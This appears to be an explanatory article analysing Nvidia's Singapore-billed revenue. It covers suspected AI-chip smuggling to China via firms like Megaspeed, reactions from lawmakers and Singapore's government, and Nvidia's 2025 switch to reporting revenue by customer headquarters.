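Most of Megaspeed's known purchases probably did not show up in the Singapore figure. When Speedmatrix, its Malaysian subsidiary, ordered servers from Aivres, Nvidia would have billed Aivres, or a distributor that supplied Aivres, for the processors. If that bill went to California, Nvidia counted the sale as United States revenue. Megaspeed's head office in Singapore and Speedmatrix's address in Malaysia did not affect which country Nvidia assigned the revenue to.

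Buying through server makers would also explain why the Senate letter's figure of nearly $12 billion is too large to fit within the "Other" line in Nvidia's headquarters table.

Aivres, which is based in California, may have had its invoices sent to a Singapore office, though no published evidence shows that it did. If it did, and if Nvidia classified orders by the location of the direct customer, sales of hardware bound for Megaspeed would have been part of the 99% of controlled compute revenue that Nvidia attributed to US-based customers. Nvidia's statement could have been accurate even though it included hardware for a company it had just stopped selling to.

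The result would be different if Nvidia classified orders by the end customer or the buyer's ultimate owner. Bloomberg's finding about the 50,000 missing chips concerns the kind of sale in which Nvidia has to rely on its partners' reports. If Nvidia's count of Megaspeed's chips was wrong by that much, its knowledge of other end customers in the region may have been incomplete too.

Direct purchases could account for much less of the Singapore figure. A Singapore company such as Megaspeed would normally be counted in the remaining 1%, which came to less than $192 million from February to July 2025. So if Nvidia's statement is accurate, Megaspeed can't have bought billions of dollars of controlled chips directly through a Singapore address in those six months. It could have bought more that way in 2023 or 2024, for which Nvidia gave no such percentage.

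Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed in June 2025, which allows another rough check. If Megaspeed had been a very large direct buyer billed in Singapore, the Singapore figure should have fallen after that, but it rose by $1.1 billion in the quarter to 27 July. This is weak evidence, because the block was in place for at most eight weeks of that quarter and growth from other customers could have hidden a fall. The following quarter would have been a better test, but Nvidia changed its reporting before publishing that quarter's results.

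### Hardware that arrived after the block

Nvidia says that since June 2025 it has refused to sell or ship anything to Megaspeed except parts and replacements that the Commerce Department allowed. Malaysian trade records show that Megaspeed imported at least 17,544 GB300 chips, worth about $787 million, in November 2025.

The internal records suggest that these chips came from Aivres. In July 2025, the month after the block, Speedmatrix recorded its order for 249 GB300 modules from Aivres. At 72 processors each, that is 17,928 processors for $804 million, or about $44,850 apiece. The November imports cost almost exactly the same per processor, so the two sources probably describe the same order, with about 98% of it delivered.

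If so, the order shows two reasons a large purchase might not appear in the Singapore figure. The buyer dealt with Aivres, an American server maker, so Nvidia would normally have counted its revenue from the sale in the United States. The hardware also reached Malaysia more than three months after the end of the last quarter for which Nvidia published a Singapore figure, so the sale might have come too late to be included even if Nvidia had invoiced Aivres in Singapore.

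In December 2026 an Nvidia spokesperson told Reuters that Nvidia had no plans to sell to the server maker Aivres and was finishing its checks on the company.

### Estimates of smuggling as a whole

Megaspeed is one company, and the total amount of smuggling is even less certain. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated in June 2025 that smugglers had moved between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips to China in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. The range is wide because so little of the trade can be observed. In October 2025, The New York Times' *A Mystery C.E.O. and Billions in Sales* cited experts who put the number at "perhaps hundreds of thousands", without tying it to a single year.

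Criminal cases give a rough minimum for the amount of smuggling. In November 2026, the Commerce and Justice departments said they had charged 17 people in six investigations with smuggling semiconductors worth billions of dollars in total. These charges are allegations, and they cover only the smuggling that investigators discovered.

The Information's 240,000 chips average 80,000 a year over three years, which is more than half the think tank's median estimate for 2024. That is a surprisingly large share, so either a small group of companies dominated the trade, total smuggling was nearer the top of the think tank's range, or the 240,000 includes chips that Chinese companies only rented.

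Comparing these numbers with Nvidia's revenue requires a price per processor. The table uses $30,500, the price in the Aivres orders, and compares the total with the $23.7 billion billed to Singapore in FY2025, which covers nearly the same months as 2024. The last row uses 300,000 as an example of "several hundred thousand".

| Chips smuggled in 2024 | Approximate value | Largest possible share of Singapore-billed revenue |
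|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | $0.3 billion | 1% |
| 140,000 | $4.3 billion | 18% |
| 300,000 | $9.2 billion | 39% |

The shares assume that Nvidia billed every smuggled chip to Singapore, which is very unlikely. If it billed none of them there, the share in each row would be zero. The shares are also somewhat too high because $30,500 includes the rest of the server. If Nvidia received 80% of that amount, the middle figure would fall from 18% to about 14%.

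Even on these generous assumptions, smuggling on the scale of the median estimate would account for less than a fifth of Nvidia's Singapore revenue. It could be part of the $7.5 billion that companies from outside the United States appear to have spent through Singapore that year, but lawful purchases of H20s, networking equipment and graphics cards could also explain that sum.

Nvidia's 99% statement leaves $192 million in Singapore billings for non-American buyers of controlled chips between February and July 2025, enough for roughly 6,000 to 8,000 H100s. If smuggling had continued at the median pace of 70,000 chips per half-year, direct sales to these buyers could have supplied only about a tenth of the smuggled chips. The other 60,000 or more would have had to come from sales that Nvidia billed in other countries or attributed to American customers.

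## How did analysts, lawmakers and Singapore's government read the figure while it was published?

Until November 2025, outsiders had only Nvidia's billing table and its caveats, and they drew three different conclusions from them, sometimes within a single article.

| Claim | Example | Does the hardware go to Singapore? | Does it break US export rules? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore used the chips | A Singapore bank buys H100s for its own data center | Yes | No |
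| Chips passed through Singapore | A trader receives H100s in Singapore and sends them to Shenzhen | Yes | Yes |
| Companies registered in Singapore bought chips for use in China | A Singapore company has H100s delivered to Malaysia, then moves them to Shenzhen | No | Yes |

Small deliveries to Singapore are evidence against most of the chips being used there or passing through it. They don't show whether a Singapore company bought chips and had them delivered elsewhere. If such a company bought H20s before April 2025, the purchase could have been lawful.

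### Late 2023: a country that seemed to buy too much

When Nvidia filed its October 2023 report, most of the press treated revenue billed to Singapore as purchases by Singapore. Mothership (2023), a Singapore news site, ranked the country as the fourth-largest purchaser of Nvidia's chips. DatacenterDynamics, a trade publication, wrote that Nvidia was "shipping a surprising amount of its products to Singapore" and put the quarter's spending at $600 per person, against $60 in the United States. Those two numbers don't match the filing. Dividing the revenue billed to each country by its population gives about $450 for Singapore and $19 for the United States, a ratio more than twice as large as the one DatacenterDynamics reported.

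Bank analysts made the best case for local use. Maybank offered its guess about data centers, and Citi analysts cited by NBC Washington saw Singapore as a growing base for specialized cloud companies that were building data centers "in the region". Citi's explanation has held up better because "the region" can include Malaysia, but neither fits Nvidia's disclosure the following May that shipments to Singapore were insignificant.

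Yeo (2023) pointed out in *Singapore Bought $2.7B Nvidia Chips Last Quarter*, a post on a Singapore investment blog, that Nvidia sorted the revenue by the customer's billing location, although the post's headline described Singapore as the buyer of the chips.

### The growth argument

Other readers were more interested in how fast the figure was rising. Tech Wire Asia reported that Singapore revenue had grown 404.1% in a year, while Nvidia as a whole had grown 205.5%. (It gave the earlier figure as $562 million. The filing has $536 million, which is the number that produces 404.1%.)

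The commentator kakashiii111 posted about Nvidia and Singapore for two years, beginning on 12 December 2023. The commentator wrote that the "relationship" started in late 2022, when companies "suddenly began billing through Singapore". The United States had restricted sales of AI chips to China just before then, in August and October 2022.

The strongest case that Chinese buyers were ordering through Singapore rests on the timing of the growth. Singapore-billed revenue rose from about $2 billion in FY2023 to $23.7 billion in FY2025, twice as fast as Nvidia's total revenue. This happened in the two years after China lost access to the best chips, which gave Chinese buyers a new reason to order through another country.

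The base figure is roughly right. Nvidia's annual report for FY2025 lists $2.3 billion in revenue billed to Singapore for FY2023. That revenue grew by a factor of 10.4 from then to FY2025, while total revenue grew by a factor of 4.8. But total revenue is a poor comparison because it includes gaming cards and other products that the AI boom barely affected. The table below shows what the Singapore figure would have been in FY2025 if it had grown at the same rate as other parts of Nvidia's business.

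| Yardstick | Growth, FY2023 to FY2025 | Singapore line at that rate | Left to explain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia's total revenue | 4.8 times | $11.1 billion | $12.6 billion |
| Revenue billed in the United States | 7.4 times | $16.9 billion | $6.8 billion |
| Revenue from data-center processors | 9 times | $20.7 billion | $3.0 billion |

The US figures in the second row are a useful check on the suspicion. According to Voronoi (2025), a data-graphics site, the United States' share of Nvidia's revenue rose from 31% to 47% over the same period. Billing there also grew much faster than Nvidia's total revenue, and the obvious reason is that American cloud companies were buying enormous numbers of AI processors. If some of them had their invoices sent to Singapore, Singapore's billing would have risen sharply too.

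This rival explanation also has a weakness, because the last row assumes that the customers billed in Singapore in FY2023 were already buying mostly data-center processors. The filings don't rule out that they were mainly makers of graphics cards. In that case, the AI boom would have had a much smaller base of data-center sales to multiply, and new customers must have arrived.

The timing fits the growth argument less well. Nvidia billed about 9.5% of its revenue to Singapore in the half-year before the first controls and about 8% from August 2022 to July 2023, so the share fell slightly in the year when Chinese companies first needed a way around the rules. It jumped to 15% only in the quarter to October 2023, when the AI boom was well under way. Smugglers may have needed a year to organize, but then the rise didn't start when the controls did, and the argument had been persuasive because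 the two seemed to start together.

Rapid growth was to be expected from American cloud orders alone, so it does little to show whether diversion added to it.

### DeepSeek turns the figure into a political question

For more than a year, the figure mostly interested investors. Then in January 2025 DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, released R1, a model that came close to the best American ones, and people in Washington asked which chips DeepSeek had used and how it had got them.

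On 29 January John Moolenaar and Raja Krishnamoorthi, the Republican chairman and senior Democrat of the House committee on China, wrote to Michael Waltz, the national security adviser. They noted that Singapore represented 22% of Nvidia's latest quarterly revenue, although Nvidia had disclosed that most of the shipments went to users elsewhere (House Select Committee on the CCP, 2025). They cited Singapore as an example of a third country with a high risk of diversion, and wanted strict licensing for countries like it unless they cracked down on shipments passing through to China.

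They treated a mismatch between billing and delivery as a sign of transshipment, which means goods physically passing through a country, though they did not claim that any particular chips had reached China this way. But Nvidia's note described shipments to Singapore as insignificant, and if little of the hardware arrived there, most of it can't have passed through.

Most of the letter was about Nvidia's H20 and H800 chips rather than Singapore. The lawmakers wrote that DeepSeek had used both extensively. Nvidia had designed the H800 to fall outside the first export controls. It could sell the H20 to China without a license at the time, so Chinese companies didn't need to go through Singapore to get it. The lawmakers' first request was for a control on the H20.

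Howard Lutnick, then the nominee for commerce secretary, testified in the Senate on the same day. When Senator Deb Fischer asked how he would deal with Chinese threats in technology markets, he answered that Nvidia's chips, "which they bought tons of, and they found their ways around it", drove DeepSeek's model (transcript in Rev's *Howard Lutnick Confirmation Hearing*). Bloomberg Law's *Lutnick Vows Stronger Curbs, Saying DeepSeek Isn’t ‘Above Board’* (2025) took this to suggest that DeepSeek had evaded the controls. Lutnick didn't mention Singapore or Nvidia's revenue in that answer, and he gave no route or number of chips. His answer is evidence of what the next commerce secretary believed, but it isn't evidence about the billing figure.

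Senators Elizabeth Warren and Josh Hawley went further in a 3 February letter to Lutnick, published by the Senate Banking Committee (2025). They wrote that industry had shipped tens of thousands of restricted chips to "shady brokers in Singapore and other countries", who smuggled them into China. They cited a Wall Street Journal investigation and a think-tank report on smuggling, and did not use the revenue share. This was a better argument because reporting on actual brokers can show that diversion happened without relying on Nvidia's billing figures. It can't show how much of the $23.7 billion was involved.

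### The first denials

Nvidia responded within days in a statement reprinted by Mothership (2025), saying that "the revenue associated with Singapore does not indicate diversion to China." The rest of the statement gave the explanation about billing addresses and customers' Singapore offices that the trade ministry also relayed.

That was true of the figure, but on whether any diversion had taken place Nvidia offered only its insistence that partners obey the law.

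Singapore's trade ministry relayed a second denial on 1 February. Nvidia had told the ministry it had no grounds for thinking that DeepSeek had got controlled products from Singapore (The Star, *Nvidia expected to abide by US export curbs, Singapore laws, says ministry*, 2025). The denial didn't cover H20s, which weren't controlled at the time. It was also limited to what Nvidia knew, and Nvidia often learned about end customers only through its partners.

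### Singapore's ministers in parliament

The fullest debate took place in Singapore's parliament on 18 February 2025. Jamus Lim, an economist and opposition member, thought the large revenue figure came from legitimate accounting, as one would expect in a business hub, and he did not accuse anyone of smuggling. But he worried that the "headline imbalance" would invite American action against Singapore, which the United States had just placed in the middle tier of its proposed AI Diffusion rule.

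According to the transcript from Singapore's Ministry of Trade and Industry, Lim compared Nvidia's $91 billion of revenue for nine months with "around $7 billion" for Singapore, which was the figure for a single quarter. Singapore's nine-month total was $17.4 billion, more than the $12 billion he gave for China. He was still correct that Singapore accounted for about a fifth of revenue.

Vivian Balakrishnan, the foreign minister, denied that there was an imbalance. He said that Singapore's trade is three times its gross domestic product and that thousands of international companies run regional or global business from there. Tan See Leng, the second minister for trade and industry, added that deliveries to Singapore made up less than 1% of Nvidia's revenue. Together, their statements were convincing evidence against the idea that Singapore used the chips, and fairly good evidence against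 the idea that Nvidia was shipping them through the country.

Balakrishnan said the "nub of the question" was whether companies were using Singapore to evade other countries' export controls. On this point, the ministers explained the law but gave no data on the buyers. Singapore enforces controls agreed by groups of countries, such as those under the Wassenaar Arrangement on arms and dual-use goods, but has no legal duty to enforce rules that the United States makes alone. According to the Ministry of Trade and Industry, Tan said in his prepared answer that Singapore still didn't condone companies using their association with the country to get around such rules, and that it would investigate deception.

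A Singapore company that openly ordered H100s for delivery to Malaysia and then sent them to China might break American law without deceiving anyone in Singapore. Nobody could have detected that company from the ministers' figures, because its hardware never entered Singapore.

The press tended to blur the difference between buying chips and receiving them. The headline *Singapore buys only small amount of Nvidia chips, official says* (Gao and Heijmans, 2025) summarized Tan's answer in terms of buying, but he had spoken of deliveries. Fortune (2025) described Nvidia's 2% as shipments to "Singapore-based customers", although Nvidia's figure was for shipments to Singapore, whoever the customer was. Readers of either report could easily have concluded that companies in Singapore had bought very little.

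### What the House committee inferred in April

The House Select Committee on the CCP made its most detailed use of the figure in *DeepSeek Unmasked*, a report published on 16 April 2025. The committee charted the shares of Nvidia's revenue from China and Singapore. In January 2022, China accounted for 25% and Singapore for less than 5%. After the export controls, the committee wrote, "this trend flips". It described Singapore as the "destination" for a significant portion of Nvidia's sales, and said the small volume of actual shipments "raises questions" about whether Chinese customers were arranging diversion.

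The word "destination" was a mistake, because the filings gave billing locations. Much of the puzzle disappears once the figure is read that way, because goods billed in one place and delivered to another haven't gone missing. But the committee's basic idea doesn't depend on that word, since Chinese customers could have switched from ordering through Chinese addresses to ordering through Singapore ones.

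China and Singapore's combined share of Nvidia's revenue supports this, and the committee could have emphasized it more. It was less than 30% in January 2022, 28% in FY2024 and 31% in FY2025. China's share shrank and Singapore's grew while the total hardly changed, as would happen if the same customers had changed their billing address.

Between FY2024 and FY2025, Singapore's share rose by 6.9 percentage points, while China's fell by 3.8 and Taiwan's by 6.2. A shift of invoices from Taiwan would therefore explain Singapore's rise at least as well as a shift from China. In dollars, revenue billed to China rose from $10.3 billion to $17.1 billion. Some Chinese companies did buy through foreign addresses, as the later headquarters figures show, but the committee's chart didn't separate their purchases from those of Taiwanese server makers or American cloud companies.

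The chart also has a problem with dates. If Singapore's share was below 5% in January 2022 and averaged 9.5% over the next six months, it had about doubled before the United States announced any controls on AI chips.

### How much of the line could DeepSeek explain?

The committee relied on an estimate by SemiAnalysis, an analytics firm, that DeepSeek had at least 60,000 Nvidia chips: 30,000 H20s and 10,000 each of the A100, H800 and H100. A Chinese company could have lawfully bought A100s before the first controls, H800s until October 2023 and H20s until April 2025. Only the H100s had been barred from sale to China from the start.

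At $30,500 each, the price per processor in the Megaspeed orders, 10,000 H100s would have cost $305 million, or 1% of the $30.5 billion that Nvidia billed to Singapore in FY2024 and FY2025. Even if DeepSeek had bought all 60,000 chips through Singapore at that price, which is far too high for H20s, they would have made up 6% of that total. DeepSeek could have obtained all its chips illegally without noticeably changing Nvidia's Singapore figure, so nobody could infer from its size how DeepSeek got them.

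This sum doesn't resolve the committee's broader concern, which was about Chinese companies in general, but it does show that the episode and the revenue figure were only loosely connected. The Diplomat (2025), for example, wrote that the size of sales to Singapore had spurred the committee's investigation into a possible pipeline for DeepSeek.

The arrests in Singapore seemed to supply the missing connection. The committee wrote that Singapore had charged three people with exporting Nvidia chips to DeepSeek in violation of US controls, and noted that the arrests came immediately after its January letter. FDD (2025), a policy brief from the Washington think tank Foundation for Defense of Democracies, repeated the connection to DeepSeek as an allegation, citing a Reuters report that the committee had relied on.

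Singapore's government described the case differently. K Shanmugam, the home affairs minister, did not link it to DeepSeek or any Chinese buyer, because the investigation was still going on. He said the police had acted on an anonymous tip, not at another country's request, and that the case was not directly tied to US export controls, Fortune reported in March. The charges were for fraud, over what the accused had told server suppliers. The committee published its version six weeks later, in April 2025, without mentioning any of this. The servers may yet turn out to have gone to China, but the committee said the charges were about something Singapore's government had not alleged.

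### A request for better evidence

On the day it published the report, the committee also wrote to Nvidia to request information that the revenue table lacked, which made the letter more useful than the chart. According to Claims Journal (2025), the lawmakers wanted a list of customers from 11 Asian countries that had bought more than 499 AI chips since 2020, and they singled out Malaysia and Singapore. Tom's Hardware's *Lawmakers demand answers from Nvidia over suspected GPU diversions to China* reports that they also asked for the type and number of chips, the dates, the end user and the stated final destination for each customer.

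Five hundred H100s in finished servers would cost about $15 million at the Megaspeed price. A list with that threshold could have identified individual brokers within a revenue line worth billions, except for any who split their orders among several companies. The stated destination could still be false, so someone would have to check it against the hardware. The lawmakers claimed fairly little in this letter. In a passage quoted by the law firm Mintz (2025), they wrote that DeepSeek's abilities suggested that "loopholes or indirect channels may still exist".

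Nvidia responded with a firmer denial than in February. It said the Singapore figure reflected billing addresses, "often for subsidiaries of our U.S. customers", and that the products went to places "including the United States and Taiwan, not to China". "Often" allows for other customers. "Not to China" is a strong claim if it covers every product, because there are signs that Chinese companies lawfully bought H20s through Singapore that same quarter. It could still have been accurate about Nvidia's own deliveries if those chips went to a server factory in Taiwan first.

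Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in May 2025 that he saw no evidence of AI chips being diverted, according to a Bloomberg report of 17 May cited in a later letter from the Senate Banking Committee. That month, the Commerce Department asked Nvidia for its records of sales to Megaspeed.

### The summer of 2025

By then some of the criticism had moved from smuggling to disclosure. In February, kakashiii111 had objected to the new heading on Nvidia's table, "Geographic Revenue Based Upon Customer Billing Location", and accused the company of inventing its own definition. The accusation was unfair, because Nvidia had been sorting revenue by billing location, and saying so, since at least 2023. The commentator also complained, with better reason, that investors use a geographic table to judge what a war or a new regulation might cost the company, and that billing locations don't help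 them much with that.

Nvidia said that over 99% of the controlled compute revenue billed to Singapore came from orders by US-based customers, and this completely persuaded some readers. In August, hardware reporter Muhammad Zuhair wrote about the record $10 billion quarter in *NVIDIA’s Singapore Revenue Hits Record High, Now Second to the U.S* and concluded that the possibility of AI chips heading from Singapore to China "isn't there".

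That goes well beyond what Nvidia had written, which covered who placed the orders but not who later used the chips. Zuhair also attributed the revenue to Nvidia's own Singapore company, confusing the seller's address with the buyer's. He did rightly note that the line included gaming products as well as AI hardware, a useful point that had been overlooked in the argument over smuggling.

On 28 August, kakashiii111 was still suspicious of the same quarter's figure, writing that buying GPUs through Singapore-based entities had become "quite popular" since the end of 2022. Both interpretations relied on a single $10.2 billion invoicing total that did not identify the buyers.

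## Why did Nvidia stop publishing a Singapore figure, and was the change proper?

The quarterly report that Nvidia filed with its results on 19 November 2025, for the quarter to 26 October, had no Singapore line. Nvidia now sorted revenue by the country where each direct customer has its headquarters, and it recast the earlier periods in the table the same way. In a footnote, it said that billing locations had "often reflected a customer's centralized invoicing location" and that it believed headquarters better represented the geography of its revenue.

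US accounting rules allow the change. It looks suspicious to some people because five months earlier Nvidia had stopped selling to Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company under US investigation.

### The order of events

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| May 2025 | The Commerce Department asks Nvidia for its records of sales to Megaspeed |
| June 2025 | Nvidia blocks sales to Megaspeed |
| August 2025 | Nvidia reports $10.2 billion of Singapore-billed revenue for the quarter to 27 July |
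| October 2025 | The New York Times publishes its investigation of Megaspeed |
| 19 November 2025 | Nvidia publishes its first table by headquarters |
| February 2026 | Nvidia uses the new method in its annual report |

Nvidia still listed Singapore in August 2025, in the first quarterly report it filed after it blocked Megaspeed. The figure was the highest it ever published for Singapore, 81% above the year before, and Nvidia gave no hint in the note around the table that it would soon drop the line. Some accounts don't separate the block from the end of Singapore reporting. Tim Scott, the Republican chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, said in December 2026 that Nvidia had changed its Singapore reporting "in June of 2025", according to IANS. Rogelberg wrote that Nvidia stopped reporting Singapore revenue "around the same time" as it blocked Megaspeed.

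Nvidia did explain the change, though briefly. The November footnote described the old method and its drawback without mentioning Singapore. The annual report said only that Nvidia had switched to headquarters because it believed this was a better representation. Someone who reads only the annual report learns that the method changed, but not that the old one used billing addresses or that it had assigned about a fifth of revenue to Singapore, which is no longer listed.

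### What the accounting rule requires

The relevant rule is Topic 280, on segment reporting, from the Financial Accounting Standards Board, the private body that sets US accounting standards. Unless it is impracticable, a company must publish its revenue from its home country and its total revenue from all foreign countries. It must list a foreign country separately if revenue from that country is material, and it must state how it assigned revenue to countries.

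The rule doesn't prescribe a method for assigning revenue to countries. Its sample table uses "location of customer", which could mean the customer's purchasing office, warehouse or head office. Singapore's share of Nvidia's revenue could be very small or very large depending on which is used.

| How revenue is assigned | Singapore's share | Period | Would Singapore need its own line? |
|---|---|---|---|
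| Customer's billing location | 22% | Quarter to July 2025 | Yes |
| Customer's headquarters | At most about 2% | Quarter to July 2025 | No |
| Shipping location | Under 2% | FY2025 | Probably not |
| Location of Nvidia's selling company | About 48% | FY2026 | Yes |

The last row uses Nvidia Singapore Pte Ltd's $104 billion of sales to outside customers.

For countries, the rule sets no percentage at which revenue becomes material. Information is material if a reasonable investor would probably consider it important. Many companies use 10% as a guide, the level at which the same rule requires them to disclose revenue from a single customer. By that measure, Nvidia had to list Singapore when it sorted revenue by billing location, but not when it sorted by customers' headquarters. In the October 2025 quarter, all countries other than the United States, Taiwan and China together accounted for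 $1.1 billion, or 1.9% of revenue, so Singapore's share was far below 10%.

Nvidia therefore couldn't easily have deleted the Singapore line while still sorting revenue by billing location. Yet in its annual report for FY2024, it used that method and left Singapore, at 11% of revenue, inside "Other countries". That omission is harder to reconcile with the rule than the one in 2025, though the senators asked about the later change.

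The requirement to list countries applies to annual reports. A separate rule also requires companies to break down revenue in quarterly reports, and geography is one of the categories they can choose. Nvidia therefore had more freedom in its November 2025 quarterly report than in the annual report three months later, where it used the same method.

A disclosure can follow Topic 280 and still be dishonest. Securities law separately forbids companies to mislead investors about anything material, and under Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) staff guidance, even a small amount can be material if it helps to conceal an unlawful transaction. Nothing published so far shows that anyone at Nvidia chose the new method to hide sales they knew to be illegal, but if someone did, the footnote and the recast figures would be no defense.

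### What the new table reveals

The table below compares the two methods for the first half of FY2026, the last six months for which Nvidia published billing figures. The figures in the headquarters column are the nine-month totals in the November report minus the October quarter. Amounts are in billions of dollars, with differences calculated before rounding.

| | By billing location | By headquarters | Difference |
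|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 44.2 | 58.6 | +14.4 |
| Taiwan | 15.7 | 16.6 | +0.9 |
| China (incl. Hong Kong) | 8.3 | 13.6 | +5.4 |
| Other | 3.4 | 2.0 | −1.4 |
| Singapore | 19.2 | No line | −19.2 |
| Total | 90.8 | 90.8 | 0 |

The new method makes Nvidia's Chinese business look much larger. Sales to companies headquartered in China or Hong Kong were 65% higher in those six months than sales billed there. The FY2025 comparison showed the same pattern a year earlier. In the quarter to October 2024, China's share of revenue was 15% by billing location and 23% by headquarters. An investor who used the old table to estimate how much revenue Nvidia would lose if it could no longer sell to Chinese companies would have underestimated the loss by about a third.

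For the quarter to July 2025, Nvidia reported that customers outside the United States accounted for 50% of revenue. In its report for the same quarter of 2026, it recast the 2025 figure as 30%. The 20-point difference moved about $9.4 billion, which American companies had spent through foreign billing addresses, into the American total. The recast didn't add or remove any sales or change where the hardware went.

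Both percentages are correct, but neither measures how much Nvidia hardware went abroad.

### What it leaves out

The change removed the only public measure of how much Nvidia billed through Singapore. The headquarters table would stay the same if American cloud companies moved their purchasing offices to Ireland or Chinese companies began buying through Malaysia.

When Nvidia removed the Singapore line, it also removed its remarks about deliveries to Singapore and the 99% statement about orders from US-based customers, which it had published in only two quarterly reports. That statement would have been more useful in the third report, which covered the first full quarter after the company blocked Megaspeed.

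The note also doesn't define "headquarters". If a subsidiary has its own head office, Nvidia could use that office or the parent's. For example, Aivres is a California server maker with ownership links to China's Inspur. Nvidia would count Aivres's purchases as American if it went by the company's own address, but might count them as Chinese if it went by the owners'. The new table is a better guide to Chinese buyers only if Nvidia traces such links.

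Four direct customers accounted for 22%, 15%, 13% and 11% of Nvidia's revenue in the October 2025 quarter, or 61% together. If Nvidia changed how it classified any one of them, at least $6 billion of revenue would move from one country to another. In the note that disclosed these shares, Nvidia also added cloud providers and "hyperscale companies" to its list of typical direct customers. It had previously given cloud providers only as examples of indirect customers.

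### The customers behind Taiwanese buyers

The headquarters table is weakest for Taiwan, because Taiwanese server makers buy for customers all over the world. Nvidia therefore added its estimate that 86% of their data-center purchases in the October 2025 quarter were for American and European end customers. Its estimate for all of FY2026 was 76%.

The annual figure suggests that the October quarter was unusual. If all of the revenue from Taiwanese customers had been for data centers, the average for the other three quarters would have been about 71%. The true average is probably a little different, because Taiwanese companies also make gaming cards, but it must have been well below 86%.

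The remaining 24% was for end customers elsewhere, including any in Southeast Asia and China. Nvidia's revenue from Taiwanese customers was $42.3 billion in FY2026, so this remainder could be as much as $10.2 billion, more than twice the $4.3 billion in the "Other" line. If a Singapore cloud company bought servers from a Taiwanese maker, Nvidia's revenue from that sale would be included in the remainder but not identified as Singaporean.

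The estimate also groups end customers by where they are based, not by where they install the servers.

### The Senate hearing of 3 December 2026

Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, had to defend the change before the Senate Banking Committee a year after Nvidia made it. Most of the hearing was about smuggling and Huang's dealings with Megaspeed, but four senators raised the Singapore figures.

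Scott thought the missing revenue line might have helped show whether Singapore, Thailand and other parts of Southeast Asia were where most chip smuggling was happening. He asked for "a complete accounting" of revenue from the region's countries and companies, and of the chips sold or shipped there. Huang promised to provide it.

Huang also told Scott that Nvidia changed its reporting because it was more helpful for shareholders "to understand where our chips were being shipped to". The new table does not show shipping destinations. Just above the table in the filing, Nvidia cautions that the end customer and shipping location "may be different from our customers' headquarters location".

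A more generous interpretation is that Huang meant headquarters better indicate where chips end up. This is often true of American cloud companies, but less true of Taiwanese server makers, which buy mostly for customers elsewhere. Neither table shows investors where Nvidia ships its chips.

Huang attributed the use of Singapore to its tax treaties. That is at best a partial explanation, because tax treaties offer little benefit for purchases of goods.

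Angela Alsobrooks, a Maryland Democrat, correctly noted that Singapore accounted for 22% of revenue in Nvidia's filing for the July 2025 quarter and that the next filing omitted the figure, which she found "really, really strange". She also called Singapore one of Nvidia's largest markets, a claim that a table of billing addresses cannot support. Huang replied that Nvidia had changed its disclosure "to address precisely your misunderstanding".

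Huang then overcorrected when Lisa Blunt Rochester, a Delaware Democrat, remarked that 22% of revenue was significant. He answered, "It has never been 22 percent." In its August 2025 filing, Nvidia had reported that Singapore made up 22% of the quarter's revenue by billing location, the same share as in the quarter to October 2024. Huang's answer would be correct if he meant deliveries to Singapore or companies headquartered there. But the senators were quoting a percentage from Nvidia's report, and he denied it without saying which measure he was using.

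His claim that Singapore "is not a region where we ship much product for destination" is better supported, since it agrees with Nvidia's shipping figure for FY2025. But it doesn't show how much hardware went to neighboring Malaysia.

Dave McCormick, a Pennsylvania Republican, noted that Singapore revenue had risen from $2 billion to $23 billion in two years, about twice as fast as the company was growing. His numbers match the revenue billed there in FY2023 and FY2025. IANS reported that he then asked Huang about Singapore as "a gateway" to chips for buyers the United States wants to keep from getting them. Orders from American cloud companies could also explain the growth. Nobody can extend McCormick's comparison to FY2026 because Nvidia published billing figures for only half of that year.

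Huang said in May 2025 that he saw no evidence of diversion, but he later told Scott, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" (Mollman and Feldman, 2026, *Jensen Huang hearing*). In his written testimony, he said he believed Nvidia had not sold restricted chips to any customer it thought was diverting them or would do so (*Statement of Jensen Huang*, 2026). That statement concerns what Nvidia believed when it made each sale, so evidence that chips reached China would not by itself contradict it.

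### Was Nvidia trying to hide something?

Shiva Rajgopal, a professor of accounting and auditing at Columbia Business School, told Rogelberg that correlation is not causation, and he thinks public information can't show whether concerns about Megaspeed led Nvidia to change its reporting. Rogelberg's article also quotes a financial audit expert who called the timing "curious" and expected people to raise questions even if it wasn't. Nvidia did not answer when Fortune asked whether the change and the block were connected.

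The details of the timing add to the suspicion. Nvidia had known for at least two years that billing addresses didn't show where its hardware went, and had warned readers of this since 2024, so it could have switched to reporting by headquarters at any time. It switched the month after The New York Times published a long investigation of Megaspeed, and the first quarter without a Singapore line was also the first full quarter after the block. Had Nvidia still published the figure, outsiders would have noticed any sharp fall in sales billed to Singapore that quarter.

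Nvidia could also have published both measures. It could have given the amount billed to Singapore in one sentence under the new table, where it included an estimate of the end customers behind its Taiwanese buyers. Its stated reason explains why it added the headquarters figures, but not why it had to remove the Singapore figure.

Nvidia also expanded its note on legal risks in the November filing. In August, the note had ended with a general sentence about legal actions "arising in the ordinary course of business". In November, Nvidia added "regulatory and government inquiries and investigations" to that sentence, without saying which inquiries it meant. The Commerce Department's request for the Megaspeed records can't alone explain the timing, because it came in May, before the August report. In September, China's market regulator announced a preliminary finding that Nvidia had broken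 the country's antimonopoly law, which would have been reason enough to add the words.

The August report is the best evidence against concealment. Nvidia had already blocked Megaspeed and knew that the Commerce Department was interested in it. Nvidia still published the largest Singapore figure in its history, and Colette Kress, its chief financial officer, discussed the figure on the earnings call. A company that wanted to hide the connection would more likely have changed its method then. Nvidia might have needed more time to recast its figures, or might have decided to change the method only after the press coverage in October, but both are guesses.

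Dropping the line would also have been a poor way to hide Megaspeed. Most of its known orders were with server makers, so they probably weren't in the Singapore figure. If it bought a lot directly and Nvidia classified it as a Singapore company, the new table should show a fall after the block. The "Other" line, which would include Megaspeed, was about $1.1 billion in the quarter to April 2025, then $1.0 billion, $1.1 billion and $1.2 billion in the next three quarters. These figures show no sign of the loss of a customer worth billions, although growth elsewhere could have offset the loss of a smaller one.

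The recast figures also showed that Chinese companies had been buying billions of dollars' worth of products through addresses outside China, which Nvidia might have preferred not to draw attention to. Nobody could have calculated this from the old table. The most detailed estimates of who was behind the Singapore billings are possible only because Nvidia published the same revenue under both the old and new methods.

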